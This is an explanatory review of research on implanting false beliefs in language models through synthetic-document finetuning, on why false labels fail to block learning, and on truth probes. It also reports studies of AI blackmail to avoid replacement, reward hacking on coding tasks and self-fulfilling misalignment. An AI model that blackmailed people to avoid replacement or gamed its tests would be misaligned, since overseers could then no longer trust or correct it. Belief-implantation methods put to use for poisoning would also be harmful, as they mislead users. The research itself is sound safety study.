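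- five claims about events after the cutoff, such as that President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days

A second language model scores the answers. It receives the question, the answer and descriptions of the true and false versions, and judges which version the answer fits. Slocum and colleagues discard answers that the judge finds ambiguous. If 60 of 100 answers fit the false version, 20 fit the true one and 20 are ambiguous, the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. They also discard refusals, which matters for events after the cutoff. On direct questions about these events, the trained model declined to answer 20% of the time and the unmodified model 50%. The judge has no category for an answer that mentions the claim and calls it fictional, which is the answer a label should produce.

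### How firmly models hold unlabelled claims

Without labels, the method worked for most of the claims. Models used the claims when writing code and making estimates, sometimes on questions several logical steps removed from the claim itself. For example, one that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When the researchers warned the models that their finetuning had contained something false, the scores fell only slightly. In debates with a second model, the trained models often defended the claims with details from the documents. They also used the claims when answering questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English.

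More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position on a claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Larger models also believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did, in model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights.

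Most of the exceptions were egregious claims, which models often gave up under challenge. A claim's plausibility to the model before finetuning was a good predictor of how strongly the model would come to believe it. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in two-option questions, and it accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief between claims on most tests. Belief typically appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the egregious claims kept increasing with more.

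### A label at the top of every document

Slocum and colleagues then added labels to the documents. The simplest described each one as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". Its scope is unclear because it doesn't identify which claims are false. A longer version summarised the false account and identified the false parts. Another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

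All of these labels weakened belief in the egregious claims, but they had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. This was true even of the label that identified the false parts, so unclear scope can't be the main reason the labels failed on the plausible claims.

The result was much the same when the researchers trained models on invented conversations instead of documents. They put the label at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply. Belief fell only for the egregious claims, and it fell slightly more when the label was in the question.

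The models could interpret the labels. When the researchers asked whether a labelled document was trustworthy, the models easily identified the label and classified the document as false. For most claims, the unmodified Llama model rated even the unlabelled documents as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its answers.

Other signs of reliability had little influence either. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous or fictional ones, or removing them entirely, made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a post about synthetic document finetuning before using the technique on it, and this did not weaken the model's belief in the claims.

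Instructing the model to pretend did prevent belief when the instruction was in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Every training conversation began with a system prompt that gave the full false account, called it false, and told the model to treat it as true while talking to the user. When Slocum and colleagues removed the system prompt after training, the model no longer showed belief in any group of claims. The same instruction at the top of a document prevented belief in the egregious claims but only partly reduced belief in the others.

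Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possible explanation for the conversations is that the prompt contained the whole false account, so the model could produce the right replies by copying from it, without storing much in its weights.

### Labels at both ends, and invented people

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) proposes a remedy and also measures what happens without it. The study used much stronger labels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Passages before and after each labelled document denied its entire content, in phrases such as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Only the opening passage could affect how the model predicted the words of the claim.

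Two of Penman's four test sets each have about 10,000 documents on a single subject, mixed with about as many ordinary texts. In one, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the documents include online arguments about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The other is about Brennan Reeve Holloway, an invented dentist in Portland. Of the remaining two sets, one covers 24 invented novelists and the other covers 50 invented entities from different fields. For these, Penman finetuned the model on each subject separately, using one paragraph and five paraphrases of it, for only 20 steps (adjustments of the weights).

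A language model then classified the answers. An answer resists the claim if it is coherent and treats the claim as false. An answer absorbs the claim if it asserts or merely builds on it, for example by inventing opening hours for Holloway's practice. Incoherent answers count as neither. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the claim, with 95% intervals.

| Test set | After plain documents | After labelled documents |
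|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

Low scores after plain documents are expected because a model that has read only plain documents about Holloway has no reason to doubt that he exists. After labelled documents, the scores should be close to 1, but they average about 0.09. The labels helped only on the mixed set, by five percentage points. They appear to have lowered the score on the dentist, though the score after plain documents varied too much for the size of the difference to mean much. The intervals reflect only changes in the order of the documents, not other sources of error such as the choice of questions.

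Penman used invented subjects because a model's earlier training data may include the real winner of the 100 metres in 2024. If the model rejects the claim that Sheeran won, it may be relying on that data and not on the label, which could explain why the two Sheeran scores are the same. Holloway is invented, so the earlier data contains nothing about him, and the model can identify him as fictional only if it learned that from the documents.

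However, a small model may make up details about an invented novelist without any training on him, and under Penman's categories, that would count as absorbing the claim. Penman gives no score for the untrained model on the novelists or the mixed set. Qwen3-8B itself judged both of these, while the stronger GPT-5.5 judged the other two.

The larger sets give better evidence, because Penman checked the model every five steps. At first, its answers about Sheeran and the dentist were close to the untrained model's neutral ones. They shifted towards belief as training went on, and the labels did little to slow this.

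Penman calls the effect Negation Neglect, a name another paper introduced earlier in 2026, and credits Slocum and colleagues with observing it first. Penman says models handle similar documents and labels correctly when they are in a prompt. Penman's method gives this some support. It uses answers that Qwen3-8B wrote when its prompt contained a document and a statement that the document was fictional, and those answers described the claims as fictional. But the prompt also included the corresponding true facts and instructions on how to answer, so the model had far more help than a label alone would give. Recognising that a labelled document is false is also easier than most of the tasks in which models mishandled "not".

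The Sheeran result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that labels weaken belief in egregious claims. An Olympic title for a pop singer is absurd, but it contradicts no basic science or history. Slocum and colleagues might have grouped it with the false versions of recent events, for which their labels did little to weaken belief. Their main model was also almost nine times the size of Penman's, and a larger model may make more use of a label when a claim is implausible.

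### From answers to conduct

A model that has learned to state a claim may still not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents until the models gave the false answer to at least 95.8% of direct questions. But the models' choices in a game that depended on those answers shifted by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Training text contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. A model might learn to behave like those systems, which is called self-fulfilling misalignment ("misaligned" conduct goes against what developers or users intend). Labelling the stories may not prevent this. According to Penman's account of the paper that named Negation Neglect, models trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as models trained on the same examples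 without labels.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on such stories that were not labelled false. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI system faces a choice and behaves well, and a second copy on as many documents in which the AI system behaves badly. A third copy received no extra documents.

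The documents came from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues and included news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots. Some are recognisable as fiction from their form alone. All three copies then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

The copy trained on good conduct scored best on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, and the copy trained on bad conduct scored worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. The two copies scored about the same on five of seven tests that used chat prompts. The copy trained on good conduct did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the other copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

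OpenAI also tested the models on longer tasks, including coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three copies did not differ significantly on average across these tests, so the stories had changed the models' behavior mainly in situations similar to those in the stories.

OpenAI also suggests some explanations that the experiment did not test. On the chat tests, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the third, perhaps because the documents made AI misconduct a more prominent topic for the model, however the stories ended. The effects might have been stronger with more than 340 million tokens, or if the stories had come earlier in training. No copy was trained on stories labelled as fictional, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would have changed the results.

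Other researchers have found larger effects from documents about conduct. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary work at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could make it either more or less frequent.

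In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the specification that sets out how they should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. They report substantially less misconduct when the models acted as agents.

Li and colleagues' documents were about the model's own specification, whereas OpenAI's were about various fictional systems. OpenAI also left out the alignment training that Li and colleagues included. Either difference might explain why the stories had so little effect on OpenAI's model.

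### Concentrated finetuning and ordinary pretraining

Language models can plainly identify much fiction as fiction. A chat model can answer that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street and also that he never existed. It learned both largely in pretraining, the main stage of training, from text in which the stories themselves are seldom labelled as fiction. Training by prediction can evidently teach a model that something is fictional, so the failures in these experiments must depend partly on how the researchers presented the claims.

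The mixture of text is one obvious difference. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, documents about a single claim made up half of the training text. Few claims take up so much of a pretraining collection. Pretraining collections also include text that discusses well-known fiction from the outside, such as reviews of the Holmes stories and biographies of Arthur Conan Doyle. The finetuning text included no such discussion of the claim. Its only statements that the claim was false were the labels, each attached to a document that went on to treat the claim as true.

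Concentrated training can also make models bring up the implanted claims where they don't belong. Slocum and colleagues' models tended to do this before the researchers added ordinary web text and a marker at the start of each document. One model had learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug in reply to a question about careers in healthcare policy.

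The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the topic of the implanted claim, but about as often when told they had learned something true. Finetuning had made the topic prominent regardless of what the model believed about it. The web text and the marker reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Slocum et al. and Penman both started from finished chat models and trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights and uses far more text.

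Labels can fail without thousands of documents. In Penman's experiment with novelists, the model trained on six short texts about each novelist, repeated over 20 steps, and then showed almost no resistance to the claims. But the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was ten times the one used for Sheeran and the dentist, and the model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted the texts.

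OpenAI's experiment used 17 times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim, which made it closer in scale to pretraining, but all of its extra documents were about how AI systems behave. OpenAI reports that Tice and colleagues had added similar documents during pretraining as well and found that misconduct increased. Neither team compared labelled and unlabelled versions of the same documents, so their results don't show how a model treats a claim that appears in a few labelled articles among billions of other pages.

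## Why a false label does not stop a claim from being learned

Much of the explanation lies in the loss. Suppose that a training document consists of the label "The following statement is false" and the claim "The Varn bridge opened in 1931". The loss is a sum over tokens, so it splits into two parts:

L = −log P(label) − log P(claim | label)

The model can lower the second part of the loss only by making the claim's words more probable after the label. If it gives "1931" a probability of p, training pushes the score of "1931" up in proportion to 1 − p, whatever the earlier words mean. The label can change p, and therefore the size of the push, but it can't reverse the push. Even a model that interpreted the label correctly would have to learn to predict "1931", because that is the next word in the document.

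A label that comes after the claim can't affect these predictions, since the model reads from left to right. Training on the label also changes the model, but it makes different words more likely. The model may learn that documents about the Varn bridge end in a denial, and still answer "1931" when someone asks for the date.

A label that comes before the claim can affect what the model learns. Training could produce a model that predicts "1931" only after such a label, or one that predicts it whenever a text mentions the bridge's opening. If every document about the bridge carries the label, both models can have the same loss. Their predictions differ only when a user asks about the bridge without the label, and no training document covers that case.

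If this argument is right, developers could change the loss so that a model reads a claim without learning to produce it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method that sets the loss to zero on tokens flagged as risky. The model can still attend to those tokens, and it still trains on the text that follows them. If a developer flagged "opened in 1931", the model would not be trained directly to produce those words but could still learn to predict a denial after them.

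### A toy model of the label

A small calculation shows how training might divide the learning between the subject and the label. It is only an illustration, not evidence about real models. Let

logit = b + w_s + w_f·f

and let the probability that the model states the claim be 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so that a logit of 0 means 0.50 and a logit of 4 means 0.98. The number b stands for the claim's plausibility before training. The weight w_s belongs to the subject and counts whenever the text mentions the bridge. The weight w_f counts only when the label is present, because f is 1 with the label and 0 without it. Both weights start at 0.

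On a labelled document, the loss has the same gradient for both weights, so they rise by the same amount. Suppose that training continues until the logit is 4. For a claim that starts at b = −4, the logit must rise by 8, so each weight supplies 4, and the logit without the label is −4 + 4 = 0. For a claim that starts at b = −1, the logit must rise by 5, so each weight supplies 2.5, and the logit without the label is 1.5. If the training documents have no label, w_s supplies the whole rise, and the logit is 4 in both cases.

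| Plausibility before training | Probability before training | After labelled documents, asked without the label | After unlabelled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| b = −1 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

This resembles the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little effect on plausible ones. In the toy model, the implausible claim requires more learning, so the label can account for more of that learning.

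The match depends on the gradients being equal. If w_s supplied 80% of the rise, the probabilities without the label would be 0.92 and 0.95, and the label would hardly matter for either claim. That would be closer to Penman's result for Ed Sheeran. Longer training also weakens the label's effect. If training raised the implausible claim's logit to 8 with equal gradients, its probability without the label would be 0.88 instead of 0.50.

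In this model, the label ends up with a positive weight, so it makes the claim more likely, as a meaningless string in the same place would. A label that the model already understood as a denial could be even worse, because it would make the claim more surprising and the model would learn more from reading it. Suppose that w_f starts at −2, so that the label at first makes the implausible claim even less likely. Training then has to raise the logit from −6 to 4. Each weight rises by 5, and the probability of the claim without the label becomes 0.73.

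### Openings that predict the text

Conversely, a model should learn a claim less well if the opening words already make the claim likely. If w_f starts at 4 for this reason, the implausible claim ends at a probability of only 0.12 without those words. Researchers use this effect in inoculation prompting, a method for keeping models from picking up unwanted behaviour. They start each training example with an instruction to produce the behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model is in use.

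Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models very rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts if their training examples had begun with "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the method as "explaining away". For a response y to a prompt x, it defines

A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

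where π₀ is the model before this training, C_s is a context with the instruction and C₀ is a neutral one. A is how much more likely the instruction makes the response. The larger A is, the less remains for the change in the weights to account for. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that fits this account: instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training also inoculate better.

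A bare false label is a poor inoculation because "the following statement is false" does not indicate which statement follows. Slocum and colleagues' longer label should have worked much better because it summarised the false account, but belief in the plausible claims hardly fell. Their instruction to pretend prevented belief only when it was in the system prompt of training conversations. Explaining away therefore fits the results from conversations better than those from documents, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

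Inoculation also leaves the behaviour in the weights. The inoculated models misbehaved again when given the system prompt "You are evil", and to some degree when given one stating that they write insecure code. *Inoculation Adapters* reports an argument by Riché and Warncke (2026) that using a fixed prompt in training ties a trait to features of that prompt. The trait may then seem to disappear partly because the test prompts differ from the training prompt.

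*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested whether the meaning of such a prompt matters. The researchers taught models an invented "quarantine" token, then put it in the system prompts of examples of bad conduct. Prompts with similar cues later brought the misconduct back. English synonyms for the token and prompts that negated the original wording often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If facts work the same way, a user who mentions that the Varn bridge story is fictional might make the model more likely to continue it. But these experiments concern conduct, so they support this possibility only by analogy.

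Sutradhar and Roger also used an opening that predicts a fact, but for the opposite purpose. They wanted a model to believe any fact a user placed in a special tag, so they trained it on documents about many false facts, each document beginning with its own fact in the tag. The model's belief in tagged facts kept rising as they trained it on more facts. This is probably because a model can easily store one fact in its weights, whereas a single rule for using the tag works for thousands of facts. In most experiments with false labels, each model learns only one claim, so a general rule for using the label would help it very little.

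### Facts as one-way associations

The toy model assumes that some of the learning attaches to the subject. On a common account of factual recall, nearly all of it does. A language model associates a subject with an attribute, so "Varn bridge" and "opened in" together make "1931" likely. The best evidence for this account is that recall often works in only one direction.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) finetuned a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights on sentences that put a description before a name. The model then produced the right name 99.9% of the time when given the description, but never produced the right description when given the name. When the sentence was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it at least 96% of the time. If training had stored the sentence as a statement the model could look up later, the order should have mattered much less.

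An association of this kind has no obvious place for a label. The question "When did the Varn bridge open?" contains the subject and the relation, which are enough for the model to recall the date. The label is attached to the document, which the question doesn't mention. For the label to help, the model would also have to recall from the subject that the date came from a false text.

Researchers dispute how much of a model's knowledge works like this. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) reviews both sides. Petroni and colleagues (2019) argued that language models can serve as knowledge bases, and people who edit models assume that they can change single facts in the weights. But a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, which suggests that it lacks a coherent picture of the world.

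The one-way pattern also has exceptions. In one, Lampinen and colleagues' model reversed facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers suggest that the other facts may support the reversed conclusion by association, even if they don't logically imply it. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles may also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to get from eagles to birds. The association account is therefore most convincing for isolated facts, such as an invented date for an invented bridge.

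### The same words in a prompt and in training

To apply a false label, a reader has to combine the statement that a document's claims are false with the fact that the document claims, for example, that a bridge opened in 1931. Lampinen and colleagues found that inferences that connect sentences are harder for language models to learn from training than from a prompt. They tested this with syllogisms about nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. A model finetuned on 69 examples scored above chance, possibly because some valid conclusions resemble their premises closely enough for the model to reach them by association. The model did much better when it was given the examples in a prompt instead.

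The gap varied with the task. On the reversed question, the prompt had a smaller advantage for comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" than for the fictional celebrities. The prompt barely helped on categories for which the training text contained only one fact, where the answer was hard to infer either way.

Splitting documents into separate sentences also improved finetuning in some tests, though it made plain finetuning worse in another. Explaining away may account for the improvement. When related sentences stay together, the model can predict one from another, so it has less need to store either in its weights.

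A model may ignore a statement about a source's reliability even when the statement is in its prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and a source that endorsed a wrong option. Gemma followed the source in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described it as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when the stated reliability was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, but Qwen3-32B followed low- and high-reliability sources at similar rates.

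*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen both shifted substantially towards the option a source recommended, even when the prompt described the source as never right, which is a good reason to rule that option out. Advice described as 1% reliable moved them more than advice described as 5% reliable. Mentioning an answer can evidently outweigh a warning in the same prompt.

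### A tag that changed what models learned

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a mark on a training text can affect how much a model learns from it, even when later questions don't include the mark. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and gave each person a random alias. The training text contained definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

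Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions after the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers about that alias, while those after the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. Because the tags were random strings, the model could learn which one was reliable only from this training.

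The researchers finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on this material and tested it on new questions about the same aliases. It answered better about aliases with reliable definitions than about aliases with no definition, and slightly worse about aliases with unreliable definitions. The model had therefore partly absorbed the unreliable definitions, even though they conflicted with every answer it had trained on.

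In the next stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for other people, with no questions to show which definitions were right. Apart from a comparison group with a new tag, half of the definitions carried the reliable tag and half carried the other. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions better if the definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind the alias.

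During this training, the losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical, so the model learned to predict the words about equally well after either tag, as the loss argument requires. But it used the definitions to different degrees when answering questions. How well a model predicts a claim's words therefore does not determine how much it relies on the claim.

When the researchers asked directly for names, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better in a version that combined the two stages. On those questions, the gap between the two original tags may show only that the model had learned to discount the unreliable one, not that it placed extra trust in the reliable one.

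Several conditions made the tag informative:

- The tags appeared on definitions of about 2,000 aliases, so the model could learn a pattern that held across claims.
- The tag predicted whether a definition was right. When the researchers made it uninformative, the difference disappeared. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the answers it had seen.
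- Other training text rewarded attention to the tag, because a reliable definition helped the model predict the answers and an unreliable one did not.
- The person's name came last in the definition. When the alias came after the name, performance was very poor and the tags made no difference to direct questions about names.

Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew with model size, perhaps because larger models know more of the facts that expose a wrong definition. The researchers also found it in other language models and in a small image classifier. It weakened when each training update averaged over more examples, but overall performance also fell.

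They considered two mechanisms. One is that earlier training changes the effect of later updates. An update on a definition improves the answers to related questions only if it moves the weights in a direction that suits those questions. Before the second stage, the direction of the definition's update and the direction that suited the questions were more similar for reliable definitions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Squared distance showed no difference or the opposite difference, which the researchers attribute to reliable definitions producing larger updates.

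The other possible mechanism is that the model stores both kinds of definition and retrieves only the reliable ones. The researchers asked the model about an alias and trained a probe to identify, from the model's activity, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe succeeded when the tag had come after the alias and failed when it had come before. A failed probe is some evidence that the model doesn't represent the property, so when the tag came first, the model was probably not retrieving it to judge whether the definition was reliable. The tag must have had its effect earlier, during training.

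A false label at the top of a document is in the same position as the tag was when the probe failed, so the model may show no trace of the label when it is later asked about the subject. Such a label can help only if the model already learns differently from text that follows one, and neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman accompanied their labelled documents with other text that rewarded doing so.

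### Rival explanations for the failure

The loss argument explains why a model can learn a labelled claim, but not why it so rarely also learns that the claim is false. Penman conjectures that the label may contain too few tokens compared with the document. If so, a longer label or a shorter document should help, but the evidence so far doesn't support this. One of Penman's opening labels has more than 60 words, and the texts about invented novelists were single paragraphs, so the labels must have made up a large share of them. The labels still failed, as did Slocum and colleagues' longer label on plausible claims. Also, once a model can predict a standard label, the label's tokens add almost nothing to the loss, however many there are.

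Another possibility is that such labels are too rare in pretraining for a model to learn what they imply about other text, though it knows what they mean. Few ordinary texts open by denying everything they contain and then continue for several hundred words as if it were all true. If so, familiar framings, such as a newspaper correction or a review that calls the story a novel, should work better than a blanket denial. Training a model on many labelled claims, along with text that shows them to be false, should also make it less likely to learn new claims that carry the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results support the second prediction, although their tags were random strings and the effect was small.

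Training may also favor the simpler solution. "The Varn bridge opened in 1931" is easier to store than the same claim with its label and a rule for using the label. According to Penman's account of the paper that named Negation Neglect, a solution that takes the label into account exists but is unstable, and further finetuning moves the model away from it. This explanation predicts that if researchers teach a model to take the label into account and then continue ordinary finetuning, the model will believe the claims again. It also predicts that labels will work better when one rule covers many claims.

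Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for a preference of this sort without labels. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a consistent false rule in another. If simplicity matters, random errors should be harder to learn than a rule, because the model has to memorise each error separately.

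Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every error his program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest of his four main models, with 86 million weights, scored 59% against random errors, while smaller ones did not favor the correct solution. When the errors followed the consistent rule, the scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and they were close to 50% when he compared solutions of equal length.

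Krestnikov also used a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with only the one error that appeared in training. By this measure, the 86-million-weight model favoured the correct solution in 87% of cases, which gives a very different impression. But a model that cannot predict which error will appear divides its probability among a dozen or so candidates, so any single error gets a low probability.

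Krestnikov then tested simplicity directly with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models find complicated rules harder to learn, the correct solution's share should have risen with the number of constants. Instead, it was 55.6% for the simplest rule and between 51% and 53% for the others. A second experiment, with up to ten competing false rules, also failed to show the expected rise. He concludes that neither experiment showed that models prefer compressible text. He did find that the main models failed to filter out consistent errors, except with the simplest rule, where the correct solution kept an advantage.

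Synthetic documents are consistent by design, so Krestnikov's results suggest that models will learn from them. The results also fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that removing contradictions strengthened belief, but they don't show that simplicity makes a model drop a label calling a claim false.

Training settings may also matter. Researchers typically repeat one claim in thousands of documents, and the repetition could overwhelm a label that would work on a claim mentioned a few times. If so, using fewer documents and more unrelated text should make the label more effective. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that both changes weakened the traces left in a model's internal activity by implanted facts, such as the one about cakes. Those traces show how prominent a topic has become, not whether the model believes the claim. Penman's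 results for the novelists also count against this explanation, because the labels failed after very little training, though at a high learning rate.

These explanations are compatible, and none has decisive support. The best-supported combination is that the loss rewards predicting the claim and that no other text in these experiments rewards using the label. A direct test would train some models on one claim labelled false and others on thousands with the same label, and would give half the models in each group extra text showing that the claims are false. If token share explains the result, neither the additional claims nor the extra text should help. If the model lacks a reason to use the label, models given both should be best at treating labelled claims as false, including new ones.

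### "Not" inside the sentence

The loss argument also applies to a negated sentence. Training on "The Varn bridge did not open in 1931" makes "1931" more probable after "did not open in", and the model may also come to associate 1931 with the bridge. But "not" has two advantages over a label. It comes after the subject, where Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probe could detect the tag, and it is common in pretraining text, where other sentences often show what it rules out. The account therefore predicts that models will learn negated claims less strongly than labelled ones, but will still learn some of the association.

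Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained the model only on the definitions, without the earlier stage that had taught it how reliable each tag was. The model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when they asked it directly for the name behind an alias, but not when they asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived.

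"Not" affected the answer to the most direct question but had no measurable effect on questions that required a further step. The researchers report this in a footnote without figures, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is. The model may have learned too little from either kind of definition for a difference in the attributes to appear. If the researchers kept their usual word order, "is not" also came before the alias, which would make it more like a label than ordinary negation.

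Kassner and Schütze's BERT model learned to predict sentences such as "x is not bad" but seldom inferred the matching "x is good".

Changing the loss can give "not" more effect on what a model learns. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021) took general statements from ordinary text, negated them, and trained BERT with an added "unlikelihood" term, −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the word to avoid. This term falls as that word becomes less likely, and the ordinary loss has no equivalent. After this training, BERT's first answer on negated fill-in-the-blank facts was wrong only 4% of the time on average. Developers using this method must identify the negated sentences and the words to penalise.

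## What a model represents about truth and negation

If a model trained on documents that call the Varn bridge story false still answers "1931", its answer doesn't show whether it holds any record that the claim is false. Researchers use probes to look for such records in a model's internal activity. Negation is a good test of whether a probe has found truth, because "not" can reverse the truth of a sentence while leaving nearly all of its words unchanged.

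### How to build a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements that people have already sorted into true and false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and runs them through the model one at a time. For each statement, the researcher records the vector at the last token in a chosen layer, since only that position can draw on the whole statement. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the vectors, without access to the text. In the usual linear version, its output is

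P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the vector for one statement, μ is the average vector in the training set, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and leaves the model as it was. The direction of w is called the truth direction. The further a vector lies along it, the more probable the probe makes it that the statement is true.

A useful probe has to work on statements unlike the ones it learned from. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe from earlier that year. They trained it on statements about several subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a subject they had left out. On Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probe was right between 69 and 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

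A probe might also create the distinction it seems to find. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one. On statements about animals, four types of probe all had an AUROC of 1.0 with the real weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones, so the distinction came from the model's training.

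### The four cases

A statement has a truth value τ (+1 if true, −1 if false) and a polarity p (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated). For a statement about whether a city is in a country, the product τp indicates association, which is +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't.

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | Association, τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
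| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either truth or association, because the two always have the same value in those statements. If it learned association, it would get every negated statement wrong, because there the two always have opposite values. A probe that detected only the word "not" would perform at chance on both kinds of statement, because it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" the same score.

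Levinstein and Herrmann inserted negations into statements about science and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested probes from three layers on these sentences. The probes had been trained on affirmative statements about other subjects. Accuracy was 37 to 41% on the negated science statements and 43 to 56% on the negated company statements. Five of the six results were below chance.

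The probes were right on about 82% of the affirmative science statements, so a probe that tracked only association should have scored about 18% on the negated ones. The actual scores, though low, were higher than that, which suggests that the probes had picked up a mixture of features.

Adding negated examples to the training raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63%. For the science test, the new probes trained on all the affirmative statements, including the originals of the test sentences, and on 550 negated statements about companies. For the company test, the negated training statements were about science instead. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting something that accompanies truth in the training statements but not in general. They accept that more varied training would probably produce better probes, but such a probe could still depend on another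 accidental correlation that nobody had thought to vary.

### The consistency condition

Negation can also help researchers build a probe. If P(p) is the probability that a claim p is true, then

P(p) + P(¬p) = 1

because exactly one of a clear-cut claim and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this condition to look for truth without any true or false labels. Such a method could in principle work on questions that people cannot answer themselves.

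Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It records the model's vector for each version and searches for a probe that minimises

[P(x⁺) − (1 − P(x⁻))]² + min{P(x⁺), P(x⁻)}²

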